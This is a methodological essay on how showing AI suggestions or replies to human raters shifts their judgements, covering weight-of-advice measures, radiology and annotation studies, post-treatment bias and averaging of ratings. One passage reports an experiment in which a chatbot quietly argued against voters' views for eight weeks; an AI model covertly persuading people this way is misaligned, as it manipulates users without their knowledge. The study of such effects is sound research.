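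The evidence applies less directly to Form B, in which a rater scores a text, learns that an AI wrote it and scores it again. Because the text hasn't changed, a lower second score amounts to admitting that authorship mattered. Raters who think it shouldn't matter have a reason to repeat their first score, while those who think the researcher disapproves of AI writing have a reason to lower it. Jordan and colleagues exclude very sensitive topics from their recommendation because repeating a question could strengthen the pressure to give an acceptable answer. Judging people for using AI may be such a topic for some raters.

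Researchers can check for distortion in their own task by having a random group of raters answer only after the exposure, but few studies are large enough to get a clear result. With the figures from the invented four-group example, detecting a one-fifth reduction in the effect would take about 2,200 raters per group. A smaller group that answers only afterward can still reveal a large distortion, such as an effect that disappears or doubles when raters answer first.

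## Judging before and after an AI suggestion

In many annotation projects, raters see a proposed answer, such as a label, score or diagnosis, to the exact question they have to answer. Researchers can then measure how far each rater moves from their initial answer toward the proposal, as a fraction of the distance between the two.

### The weight of advice

Psychologists study this with the *judge–advisor system*, which *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* credits to Sniezek and Buckley. One person, the judge, makes a decision after receiving advice from someone else, usually a stranger who isn't present. In the version that matters here, the judge gives an initial estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate. The usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

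weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If the initial estimate is 4, the advice is 8 and the final estimate is 5, the weight is (5 − 4) / (8 − 4), or 0.25, meaning the judge moved a quarter of the way toward the advice. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it. A rater in the dog dispute who goes from 7 to 5 after seeing an AI verdict of 3 has a weight of 0.5.

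Studies typically find that people give advice an average weight of about 0.3 and their own opinion about 0.7, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. Psychologists call this preference for one's own opinion *egocentric discounting*. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes it to people's confidence in their initial decision combined with low trust in the advice.

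Whether 0.3 is too low depends on how good the advice is. If the judge and the adviser make unbiased and unrelated errors, the weight that minimises the average squared error is:

best weight = judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + adviser's error variance)

The best weight on the advice is 0.5 if the adviser is as accurate as the judge, and 0.8 if the adviser's typical error is half the judge's. A weight of 0.3 would suit an adviser whose typical error is about one and a half times the judge's. The formula doesn't help with the dog dispute, because nobody knows the correct score.

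### Where the measure breaks down

If the rater's first score and the AI's suggestion are both 7, the formula divides by zero. Researchers have to leave such cases out, even though the agreement may have made the rater more confident.

Weights are also less reliable when the advice is close to the rater's initial answer. When the advice is one point away, a one-point slip produces a weight of 1 or −1, but when it is five points away, the same slip produces only 0.2 or −0.2. An average of individual weights can therefore depend heavily on these close cases. Researchers can reduce this problem by fitting a single line that relates each rater's movement to the distance of the advice, which gives distant advice more influence on the result.

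Some weights fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A rater who goes from 4 to 7 after advice of 5 has a weight of 3, and one who moves away from the advice has a negative weight. Researchers often change weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1, but this can make advice appear to influence raters when it doesn't. If raters ignore the advice and their answers vary randomly, about half the changes will be towards it and half away from it. Setting the negative weights to 0 then makes the average weight positive.

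The average also doesn't show how people use advice. *In human–machine trust* cites Soll and Larrick's observation that an average weight can suggest everyone blends the two opinions when people may be using a mixture of strategies. If three raters in ten copy the AI and seven ignore it, the average is 0.3, the same as if all ten had moved 30% of the way.

Regression to the mean can also look like advice-taking. In the earlier example, raters who first answered 9 averaged 7 the second time, although they had ignored an AI score of 3. Their apparent weight of advice is (7 − 9) / (3 − 9), or 0.33, about the typical figure in the literature. A correlation of 0.9 between the two ratings, instead of 0.5, is more plausible when people answer twice within minutes, and it would reduce the false weight to 0.07. Researchers can estimate this false weight from a comparison group that answers twice without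 advice.

Labels have no distances between them, so the formula doesn't apply. The nearest equivalent is the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the rater changes to the suggested label.

### What suggested labels do to a dataset

Many projects skip the initial answer and show the suggestion straight away. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the suggestions' effect by comparing separate groups, so nobody answered both with and without them. Their 410 online annotators marked which themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, appeared in excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, a control group worked without help, while other groups saw labels suggested by the language model GPT-4 as plain text, as text identified as AI-generated, or already highlighted on the form.

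Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts in each condition. The table shows how many of GPT-4's labels the annotators also chose.

| Annotators who had to agree on a label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Majority voting probably makes the influence on individuals look larger than it was. If every annotator independently had the same chance of choosing each suggested label, a rise in that chance from 45% to 70% would raise the majority figure from about 40% to 84%. Real annotators and labels vary more than this, but a moderate shift in individual answers can still change many of a dataset's majority labels.

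The suggestions also made the models look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed and wrong labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority labels of annotators who worked unaided and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions as plain text. The score for Llama, another language model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators saw Llama's own suggestions.

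Annotators seem to have followed whichever model they saw, though some may have learned from a suggestion that pointed out a theme they had missed. If the suggestions had only helped everyone find the same correct labels, the two models' labels should have been very similar, but Llama's scored only 0.62 when judged against GPT-4's. Following a model's suggestions could change a study's conclusions. For example, the majority of annotators found the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 excerpts when unaided and in 19 after seeing GPT-4's suggestions.

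Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident but weren't faster. They spent 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 54 in the control group, although they also answered an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with correct answers, asking 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. They also compared separate groups, but everyone saw suggestions and nobody gave an answer beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions made people more or less accurate than they would have been alone.

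Each worker checked ten figures. Beck and colleagues randomly varied whether the first three were all correct or all wrong, whether workers had to supply the correct value when they rejected a figure, and whether the most accurate tenth of workers would earn a bonus. Neither the accuracy of the first three figures nor the bonus made a meaningful difference to the remaining seven answers. Workers who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures, including fewer correct ones. They were 68% accurate, compared with 66% for the others, but this difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for other factors.

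Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. Those who had expressed more scepticism in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. Their higher accuracy may depend on how often the AI was wrong. Four of the seven figures that counted towards accuracy were wrong, so a worker would have scored 57% by rejecting them all and 43% by accepting them all. If the AI were right nine times in ten, sceptics might be less accurate because they reject its answers more readily.

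Workers caught 82% of spelling errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors they had to apply the reporting rules to find. The second kind may have been hard to catch anyway, and a group working without AI suggestions would have shown whether the suggestions made it harder.

### A provisional diagnosis before the AI's

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether recording an answer first protects people from an AI's influence. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined the same 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start. The other eight recorded provisional answers, then saw the assessment and could revise them. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those that scored 60% or more.

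The study mainly compared separate groups, but the eight radiologists who gave provisional answers did so before seeing the AI's answers, then answered again afterward. The "clearest findings" in the table are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

| Final answers | AI shown from the start | AI shown after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
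| Marked a flagged finding as present | 71% | 65% |
| Marked an unflagged finding as present | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy, clearest findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy, clearest findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

The two-point difference in agreement looks small partly because most dogs did not have most of the findings, so everyone agreed with the AI on most of them. Fogliato and colleagues also looked at findings that scored close to 60%, the threshold for a flag. An X-ray that the AI scores at 59% should look much like one it scores at 61%, so a sudden jump in diagnoses at 60% is probably due to the flag. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points when the AI's output was visible from the start and 11 points when it was shown later.

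Even the 11 points may not come entirely from the flag. After seeing the AI's output, the radiologists who had given provisional answers added only 47 flagged findings out of roughly 1,160 opportunities, or about 4%. Much of their jump therefore probably existed before any flag appeared, perhaps because the fitted curves don't quite match the data. The same problem would enlarge the other group's jump, so the difference between the groups is better evidence than either figure alone.

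The radiologists revised 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, which the researchers calculated was about 5% of the cases where the radiologists had disagreed with the AI. Their agreement with the AI rose by about half a percentage point, compared with the two-point difference between the groups. The AI's assessment therefore seems to have influenced diagnoses several times more when it was shown from the start than when it was shown afterwards.

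With 19 people, that ratio is very uncertain. The researchers had selected 24 radiologists and balanced the groups by experience, but five didn't complete the task. The test of the two-point difference was also one-sided. An early flag made almost no difference for findings that needed urgent care. The groups marked 67% and 65% of flagged critical findings as present, compared with 76% and 65% of flagged non-critical ones. Radiologists may have examined the critical findings more carefully whatever the AI suggested.

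Fogliato and colleagues cite three earlier experiments with lay participants. Answering first slightly improved predictions in one, made no detectable difference in another, and made people less likely to follow wrong advice in the third.

### Sequential reading in radiology

Radiology researchers have long used a before-and-after procedure to test computer-aided detection, software that marks possible abnormalities on scans. In a *sequential reading design*, a radiologist reads a scan unaided and records the result, then immediately sees the software's marks and records a second result. The difference in accuracy between the two readings is the estimated benefit of the software. In a *cross-over design*, the radiologist instead reads each scan with and without the software in separate sessions, using the software in the first session for half the scans.

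The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such software, accepts both designs. Its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a non-binding guidance document, matches the design to the product. Sequential reading suits software that doctors will consult only after reading the scan themselves, since the study then follows the same steps as the clinic. If the software's marks will be visible from the start, the guidance suggests a cross-over design, with at least four weeks between sessions so that readers forget the scans.

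Statisticians like sequential reading because the two readings happen close together, so a reader's judgement varies little between them and the estimate is more precise. The design also needs only one session.

The FDA guidance objects that readers get extra time with each scan and might have found more on a second look even without the software's marks. It also warns that readers may report too little the first time because they know they will get another chance, which would exaggerate the software's benefit.

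In an older mammography study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, radiologists always read the images unaided first and then with the software, and they detected more cancers with it. The software may have helped, or they may have done better because they were looking a second time. According to the paper, the second look was probably not a major source of bias, because remembering an image doesn't necessarily make a reader more accurate.

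To discourage careless first readings, the FDA guidance suggests randomly ending some cases after the unaided reading. Readers would learn that a case has ended only after they answer, so any first answer might be their only one. Researchers who collect ratings of AI text could do the same, but this wouldn't remove the effect of a second look. Removing that effect would require some readers to look again without seeing any marks.

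*What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* (Obuchowski, Meziane and colleagues, 2010) compared the designs using two studies that had collected both kinds of unaided reading. In the larger study, 19 readers looked for polyps in colon scans of 100 patients. The table gives their results for individual colon segments. Sensitivity is the share of segments with polyps that readers identified, and specificity is the share of segments without polyps that they correctly judged to be clear.

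| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, in a separate session | 46.5% | 98.4% |
| Unaided, just before the aided reading | 48.7% | 98.1% |
| Aided | 51.7% | 97.5% |

Readers found slightly more polyps unaided when they knew they would use the software afterward, the opposite of what the FDA guidance warns about. They may have tried harder because they expected the software to show anything they missed.

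Obuchowski and colleagues conclude that the designs give similar estimates and that sequential reading can save time and money. The differences in accuracy are small, but they are large relative to the software's benefit. Sensitivity improved by 5.2 percentage points compared with the separate session and by 3.0 points compared with the sequential reading, which is about 40% less. The 95% confidence intervals are 1.2 to 9.3 points and 1.5 to 4.6 points, so the true difference between the two improvements could be much smaller or larger.

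The narrower interval shows that sequential reading is more precise, as asking twice was in the survey experiments. Those experiments also found smaller effects when people answered beforehand, but the smaller benefit here must have a different cause. Both comparisons use the same aided reading, so the benefit is smaller only because the first answers were better, not because readers were reluctant to change their minds.

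### Resisting good advice

Someone who has committed to an answer may reject advice that would have improved it. The veterinary radiologists who answered first were 90% accurate, and the AI was 94% accurate. They could have gained about four percentage points by copying the AI, but they kept their own answer in about 95% of disagreements.

A radiologist who had looked for a finding and not seen it had good reason to doubt an AI flag, even though the AI's overall accuracy was 94%. Much of that accuracy came from the many findings it correctly left unflagged. Only 52% of the findings it flagged were present, according to the majority opinion of other radiologists.

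The results for the clearest findings show the trade-off. Seeing the AI from the start made radiologists two points more accurate when it was right and four points less accurate when it was wrong. If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, early advice pays off when

2 × *p* > 4 × (1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above two-thirds. The margins of error are about as large as the differences, so two-thirds is only a rough illustration. Still, recording an answer first can protect people from an unreliable AI and cost them accuracy with a reliable one.

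Consistency pressure and effort may each explain some of the resistance. The radiologists had already worked through 33 findings and had to reopen their analysis to change anything, and many spent little time on the AI's assessment. They also called it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, although a difference that large could be chance with so few people. If the difference is real, asking for an answer first would also distort a study of how helpful people find an AI.

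Fogliato and colleagues suggest showing radiologists the AI's answer from the start, but asking them to write down their reasons when they disagree with it on a critical finding. This might make them take the advice more seriously, but it would leave no record of what they thought without the AI. Researchers who need that record have to collect it before the AI's answer appears. Resistance to good advice is then a problem only for the second rating.

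### Prior scores and AI judges

Replacing raters with AI judges doesn't by itself make judgements independent. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight language models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. When the prompt described the text as a revision and included a random earlier score below 4, seven of the eight gave lower scores on average, by up to 0.7 points. The prompt also included an attempt number, so the earlier score may not have caused the whole drop. In a further test with one model and one text, telling the model to disregard this information didn't reduce the drop. If researchers know that a model's prompt contains an earlier score, they can delete it, whereas they can't delete a score from a person's memory.

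## Evaluations of text that recorded early judgements

Some researchers who evaluate text have recorded what raters thought before showing them something that might change their minds. Four such studies, published between 2022 and 2026, differed in which answer they relied on and whether raters could later see or change the first one. Two used image descriptions written by people to test automatic metrics meant for generated ones.

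### Scoring a description before seeing the image

In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, 59 sighted participants each scored 19 descriptions of images in Wikipedia articles, before and after seeing the images. They used five-point scales to judge overall quality, relevance, irrelevant detail and how well the image fitted the article. They answered a fifth question, about imagining the image, only before seeing it, because the question would not make sense afterwards. After seeing each image, participants could view their earlier answers and keep or change them.

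Another 16 participants, who were blind or had low vision, rated 68 of the descriptions once. The researchers treated these ratings as the main evidence of what makes a description useful. The sighted participants' two answers can therefore be judged by how closely each agrees with these ratings.

For most questions, neither the earlier nor the later answer was clearly better. The accessible web version of *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* reports that the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was about 0.5 for overall quality and above 0.6 for relevance. Both correlations were about 2% lower after the sighted participants had seen the image, far too small a difference to matter with 68 descriptions. For the question about fit, however, the correlation dropped from 0.82 to 0.67.

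The wording of that question stayed the same after the reveal, but the two groups were no longer judging the same thing. Everyone had first had to work out from the description what the image showed, but the sighted participants could now judge the image itself.

Even before seeing the image, sighted participants judged descriptions differently from blind and low-vision participants, who gave longer descriptions higher overall scores. The sighted participants showed no such preference. Later researchers have asked the intended readers directly. *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (2024) presents a system that adapts descriptions to the surrounding web page and reports feedback from 12 blind or low-vision people on generated descriptions.

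The main conclusion of the 2022 study was that a description's value depends on the article around it, so metrics that ignore the article are inadequate. Relevance helped to predict overall quality among both blind and sighted participants, which supports this conclusion. The study can't be used to estimate how much seeing an image changes people's ratings, because no group rated the descriptions twice without seeing the image.

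### Why ContextRef favoured the second rating

*ContextRef*, which shares three authors with the 2022 study, used 204 descriptions by Wikipedia editors and gathered 768 annotations, or almost four per description. Each rater scored five descriptions before and after seeing the images, again with the earlier answers in view. The researchers tested how closely automatic metrics agreed with the ratings. They reported results for both ratings but gave more weight to the second.

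One of their two reasons for preferring the second rating was that, in the 2022 study, sighted people's ratings had supposedly matched blind people's slightly better after the image appeared. This is a poor reason, because the web version of that study reports slightly lower correlations after the image appeared, and the paper itself found no qualitative difference.

The other reason was that sighted raters can't tell whether a description is true until they see the image. The results support this. For 25 of the images, at least one rater reported a possible error, such as a description that put an aircraft in the wrong corner. Raters gave these descriptions lower ratings than the others after the reveal, but not before it.

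The errors also explain much of the difference in how well the metrics performed. CLIPScore, which measures how well a text matches an image, had a correlation 0.17 higher with the second ratings than with the first. When the researchers left out the descriptions with reported errors, the difference fell to 0.03. For two similar metrics, it fell from 0.17 to 0.09 and from 0.13 to 0.05. A low score for a false description should not count against a metric just because it differs from the ratings of people who could not have known the description was false.

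The researchers had chosen a version of each metric by its agreement with the second ratings, which would tend to make those ratings look easier to predict. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because they did this for every metric, and another kind of metric, which scores a description by the probability a language model assigns to it, didn't do consistently better on the second ratings.

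*ContextRef* therefore gives good reason to use the second rating to judge accuracy. The reason is weaker for questions that don't depend on whether the description is true. Someone who can see the image may not notice that the description leaves out something a blind reader would need, because they have already got it from the image.

### Edited replies beside their originals

The image studies revealed something raters needed in order to check the text. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025) instead revealed an earlier version of the text. They were developing small language models that rewrite harmful AI replies, and wanted to know what people thought of the rewrites. Their 57 participants all worked for the same multinational company.

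In the first stage, participants saw only the rewritten replies and rated three for fairness and three for relevance. In the second stage, they rated the same six replies again, shown beside the harmful originals. They also judged six new pairs on whether the rewriting had removed the harm and kept the meaning.

Scores for the rewritten replies fell after participants had seen the originals. Candello and colleagues tested the change with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares pairs of ratings by their rank order (p = 0.0001). They don't report how large the drop was, though they describe scores as mostly stable. If they treated all of a participant's ratings as independent, the p-value is too small. The paper is also inconsistent about how many replies people saw, since the description of the procedure gives six for the first stage and the results section gives twelve.

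Candello and colleagues conclude that seeing the originals influenced the ratings, and suggest that it made participants think more critically. The design can't establish that influence, because everyone rated the rewritten replies alone and then beside the originals, and no group rated them twice without the originals. Some or all of the drop in ratings could therefore come from repetition, tiredness or shifting standards.

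A second reading alone may have lowered some scores. Participants disliked grammatical errors, and several of the rewritten replies were barely readable. One, about whether a writer's clothes affect readers, trailed off into how "someone else chooses fashion according to trendsetters like magazines". Raters who skimmed this the first time could have noticed the problem when they reread it, regardless of what appeared beside it.

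Even if the originals caused the drop, participants may not have become more critical. One question was which of two universities was more prestigious. The original reply rudely named one, while the rewritten reply said that both offered a good education. An evasive reply looks less relevant beside one that answers the question. The drop would then come from a contrast effect, or from participants learning what the rewriting had removed.

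Contrast should have the opposite effect on fairness ratings, because an insulting original makes a polite replacement look fairer. The paper reports a single test for both questions, so a large drop in relevance could hide a rise in fairness. When participants had to choose between the two versions, they preferred the rewritten one 88% of the time for fairness and 63% of the time for relevance, so they could evidently lower their rating of a reply and still prefer it to the original.

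A lower second rating is also not necessarily a more careful one. The researchers could have tested for care by planting faults in some of the rewritten replies and checking whether second ratings distinguished these from sound replies better than first ratings did. They could have tested whether seeing the originals changed the ratings by showing them to a random half of the participants in the second stage while the others rated the same replies alone again. With 57 people, this comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations between the two groups' average change in rating, so it could miss a moderate effect.

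### A verdict that participants couldn't change

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, asked for an early judgement for a different purpose. They suspected that tests for sycophancy (flattery or undue deference by AI models) also penalise replies that are merely considerate, so they compared blunt replies with "receptive" ones, which acknowledge the other person's point of view without giving in to it.

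The 200 participants, recruited online, each received five disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. Participants first judged the writer on a five-point scale from "definitely not in the wrong" to "definitely in the wrong", or answered that they were unsure. They then read two replies side by side, in random order, and couldn't go back to change their verdict. One was an original reply by a Reddit user or an AI model, and the other was a more receptive version rewritten by AI. Both replies told the writer they were in the wrong.

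Participants rated the quality of each reply from 1 to 7. They also chose which reply the writer would be more likely to listen to and which reply's author they would rather ask for advice, on scales from −2 (definitely the original) to +2 (definitely the receptive version). The table shows the average preference for the receptive version, with 95% confidence intervals for quality. "Blamed the writer" refers to judgements by participants who decided the writer was in the wrong.

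| Original written by | Participants | Difference in quality | Likely to be listened to | Preferred for advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | All | 1.50 (1.33 to 1.67) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| A person | Blamed the writer | 1.66 (1.45 to 1.86) | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| An AI model | All | 0.13 (0.02 to 0.24) | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| An AI model | Blamed the writer | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) | 0.28 | 0.26 |

Isley and colleagues could use the early verdict to test whether people preferred the receptive reply because they sympathised with the writer and the reply treated the writer more kindly. If so, the preference should weaken or disappear among people who blamed the writer.

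It was slightly stronger for replies by people. Participants blamed the writer in 62% of their judgements. If that share was the same for replies by people, the quality difference must have been about 1.2 points in the remaining judgements, compared with 1.66 in those where they blamed the writer. This is good evidence that sympathy doesn't explain the preference.

The evidence is weaker for replies by AI models. The quality difference was almost the same among people who blamed the writer as among everyone, but the confidence interval for those who blamed the writer includes zero. That interval is wider partly because the group made fewer judgements, so it doesn't show that the preference disappeared. The other two preferences remained clearly positive. The effects were probably smaller than for replies by people because the models' original replies were already more receptive, which left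 less to improve.

Isley and colleagues also used the verdicts as evidence of what people think unaided. When the top Reddit comment and an AI model had both blamed the writer, participants still judged the writer not in the wrong 27% of the time. They take this as a reason not to treat the top comment as the correct answer.

However, only the first of each participant's five verdicts was fully unaided, because participants saw two replies blaming somebody after each verdict. If these replies made participants harsher, the fully unaided figure would be higher than 27%, which would strengthen the argument.

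Participants gave only one verdict per dispute, so the experiment can't show whether the replies changed anyone's mind about the writer. Isley and colleagues didn't need to measure that change because they were comparing the replies with each other.

### Splitting results by a later answer

If Isley and colleagues had asked for the verdict after showing the replies, the same split could have misled them. Both replies blamed the writer, so some participants might have changed their minds, and those who did may have been the ones who found the receptive reply most convincing.

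In this invented example, ten raters read a dispute and two replies. The last column shows how strongly they prefer the receptive reply, from −2 to +2.

| Raters | Verdict before the replies | Verdict after the replies | Preference for the receptive reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | In the wrong | In the wrong | 1 |
| 2 | Not in the wrong | In the wrong | 2 |
| 2 | Not in the wrong | Not in the wrong | 0 |

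If the researcher splits the raters by their earlier verdict, the average preference is 1 in both groups, so prior opinion makes no difference. Splitting them by their later verdict gives an average of 1.25 among the eight who blame the writer and 0 among the two who don't. Two of those eight blame the writer because a reply persuaded them, so the second split wrongly makes it look as if only people who blame the writer like receptive replies.

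Political scientists call this *post-treatment bias*. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn that researchers often distort their results by controlling for something the treatment may have changed. This can ruin a comparison even between randomly assigned groups.

Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which White and colleagues emailed election officials under names that suggested either a Latino or a white, non-Latino sender. Officials answered 64.8% of emails from the Latino names and 70.5% of the others. White and colleagues then compared the friendliness of the replies, which meant leaving out officials who hadn't answered.

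Suppose that officials who would answer either sender are equally friendly to both, with replies that score 6 out of 10. The other 5.7% answer only white names, with curt replies that score 2. The average is then 6 for Latino names and about 5.7 for white names. Latino senders appear to receive friendlier replies, although no official treated them better and some ignored them.

Excluding raters because of an answer they gave after reading the text can cause the same problem. The trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues kept only people who could identify the advice and its source after reading it. If one kind of advice is easier to remember, the people left in each group may differ in ways that affect their moral judgement.

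*ContextRef* excluded 190 of its 358 raters. Its attention check asked how much a description added to an identical caption, and raters failed if their answer was too high either before or after they saw the image. Because every rater saw the image, there were no separate groups for the exclusions to unbalance. But the check also removed raters who answered correctly before seeing the image and incorrectly afterward, so the remaining raters may have changed their answers less than the original group would have.

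Collecting the answer early avoids post-treatment bias but may prime people. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* illustrates the choice with a Kenyan experiment by Horowitz and Klaus on campaign speeches about land. The experiment tested whether such speeches worked better on people who felt their land rights were insecure. Asking about land rights first could make everyone think about land, including people who then heard a speech that didn't mention it. Asking afterwards would let the speech influence the answer.

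Horowitz and Klaus therefore randomly assigned people to be asked before or after the speech. The estimates were in the same direction in both groups, but with fewer than 190 people in each, neither was statistically significant alone. Isley and colleagues could use a similar design to check whether giving a verdict first changes how people rate the replies. They could then split the results by prior opinion only among participants who gave the verdict first.

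### Displaying, hiding and locking the first answer

Locking a rater's first answer prevents the rater from changing it, but displaying or hiding that answer during the second rating affects the new answer. Researchers can lock an answer and still display it. In the image studies, raters submitted their first answers before the image appeared and then gave new answers with the old ones in view, so the researchers had a record of both.

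Without a lock, a rater in the dog dispute who had given the man a 7 could read the AI reply, then go back and change the 7 to a 5. The dataset would then contain a supposedly early answer that the reply had influenced. A small drawback of a lock is that raters can't correct a wrong click. Researchers can mostly avoid this by locking the answer only when the reply appears.

If the form shows raters their first answer beside the second question, they don't have to remember it, so fewer changes should be accidental. This suits a study like *ContextRef*, where researchers wanted raters to correct their first impression if the image showed it was wrong.

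Showing raters their first answer when the question is repeated makes that answer easy to keep. Raters who want to seem consistent can see which number to repeat, and if the form has already filled it in, they don't have to do anything. Others may take the display as a hint that they should change their answer. A study that measures how far an AI reply sways people could therefore underestimate or overestimate the effect.

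Hiding the first answer can work fairly well even within a single session, since most people whose answers changed in the surveys by Jordan and colleagues couldn't correctly report how they had changed. But hiding it also allows more accidental changes. Candello and colleagues don't report whether their participants could see their first scores, which makes the stability of those scores harder to interpret.

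None of the four studies compared showing raters their first answer with hiding it. Researchers could test this by showing the first answer to a random half of the raters and letting only some raters in each half read the AI reply. If showing the answer reduced the reply's average effect, raters would probably be sticking to their first answer. If the average effect stayed the same but individual changes varied less, showing the answer would mostly have removed noise.

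## When to keep only the first rating

From a rater who answers twice, a researcher can report the first rating, the second, their average or the gap between them. In the dog dispute, those are 7, 5, 6 and −2. The case for reporting only the 7 as the rater's opinion of the man has five premises:

- The target judgement is what raters think without the content.
- Raters gave the first rating before every exposure that matters for that target.
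- They already had the information the question requires.
- Averaging in the second rating would add half of the exposure and repetition effects.
- The researcher settled on the first rating before seeing the data.

All five are open to objections, and some of the objections limit when a researcher should use the first rating alone.

### Unaided, unexposed and informed

Only the 7 shows what the rater thought unaided, even if the 5 is wiser. A critic could call the 7 hasty, because the AI reply may have pointed out something the rater missed, and artificial, because many people now ask an AI before making up their minds. Using unaided ratings matters most when researchers are checking the AI itself, because raters who have seen its verdict can make it look better than it is, as Schroeder and colleagues found with GPT-4. A researcher who wants more considered opinions can ask raters to reread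 the man's account or list reasons on both sides, without showing them the reply.

A first rating can be useful even though most raters have read AI text elsewhere and many have read replies to earlier items in the same session. It only has to come before the exposures that would defeat the study's purpose, and those depend on the question. For this reason, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured two kinds of persuasion with answers given at different times. They gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. In the final survey, everyone answered three questions about basic income immediately before and after a short chat. For one of the other groups, that chat openly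 argued against their view, and for everyone else it was about autumn.

Velez and colleagues used answers given before the final chat to measure the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion, and found that opinions had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. These answers came after weeks of exposure, but they were the right ones to use because the chat could not have affected them. To measure the effect of the open argument in the chat, the researchers used the answers given afterwards and found a shift of 0.36 standard deviations.

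The premise about information fails more often. *ContextRef* preferred the second rating partly because nobody can tell whether a description of an image is true without seeing the image. Whether other questions about accuracy need the second rating depends on what else raters see at the same time. If a source document and an AI judge's verdict appear on one screen, the second rating reflects both, although raters need only the source. The researcher can show the source, ask the question, and only then reveal the verdict, so that raters have the information they need and the verdict doesn't influence their answer.

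### What averaging adds

Several influences can move the second rating away from the rater's unaided judgement, θ. In the earlier notation, A stands for anchoring and priming, L for learning, K for repetition, and I for any change in the reply's effect caused by asking first. With noise e1 and e2, the average of the two ratings is

average = θ + (A + L + K + I)/2 + (e1 + e2)/2

The average therefore includes half the effect of anything that influenced the second rating. The dog rater's 6 matches neither their opinion before reading the reply nor their opinion after.

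The argument for averaging is that it reduces noise. If the noise in the two ratings is independent and equally large, averaging halves its variance. Suppose that the reply shifts all of *n* raters by the same amount. The average of both ratings then has a smaller expected squared error than the first rating alone when

shift² < 2 × noise variance / *n*

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one point. With three raters per item, the usual number in evaluations of generated text, averaging the two ratings would help if the shift were smaller than about 0.8 points. That's a serious argument for averaging when the researcher needs a score for one item, but a much weaker one when the researcher combines many items, because combining them reduces the noise but not a shift in a constant direction. Over 1,000 items, averaging the two ratings would help only if the shift were below about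 0.03 points. Researchers can also reduce noise without adding the reply's influence, by recruiting more raters or by asking the question again before anyone reads the reply.

### Choosing before seeing the data

A researcher who looks at the results before choosing which rating to use has several chances to find something publishable. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated comparisons between two groups of 20 people with no real difference between them. The imaginary researcher could test either of two outcome measures, which had a correlation of 0.5, or their average. At least one of the three tests was significant at the 5% level in 9.5% of the samples.

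A researcher with a first rating, a second rating and their average has the same three options. Two ratings by the same person often correlate well above 0.5, which makes the inflation smaller. But researchers can usually also choose which raters to exclude, what to adjust for and when to stop collecting data. In the simulations, combining four kinds of choice raised the false-positive rate to 61%. To show how absurd the results can be, Simmons and colleagues used such choices in a real experiment and found a statistically significant effect of listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four", which appeared to make students almost a year and a half younger.

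*Preregistration*, which means recording a dated analysis plan before collecting the data, prevents this kind of selection. It can also commit researchers to a bad plan. For example, they might discover that many raters read the scale backwards the first time and noticed only when they saw the question again. The researchers should then report the planned result next to the corrected one and explain the difference. Preregistration also doesn't ensure that the first rating measures the right thing. A study of how persuasive an AI reply is can't use the first rating as its outcome, even if the plan was preregistered, because raters give that rating before they see the reply.

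### Why collect a second rating at all

A researcher who wants only unaided opinions doesn't need to show raters the AI-generated reply or ask again. Asking once takes less time, and raters who don't expect a second rating have no reason to hold back effort on the first.

A second rating can show whether it was necessary to ask raters before they saw the AI text. Suppose a team has labelled thousands of disputes with AI replies on the screen. For a new sample, it collects ratings before and after the reply, and a comparison group answers twice without seeing one. If the reply barely changes the ratings, the team has some reason to trust its old labels. If the reply changes them a lot, the team knows in which direction the old labels are probably biased.

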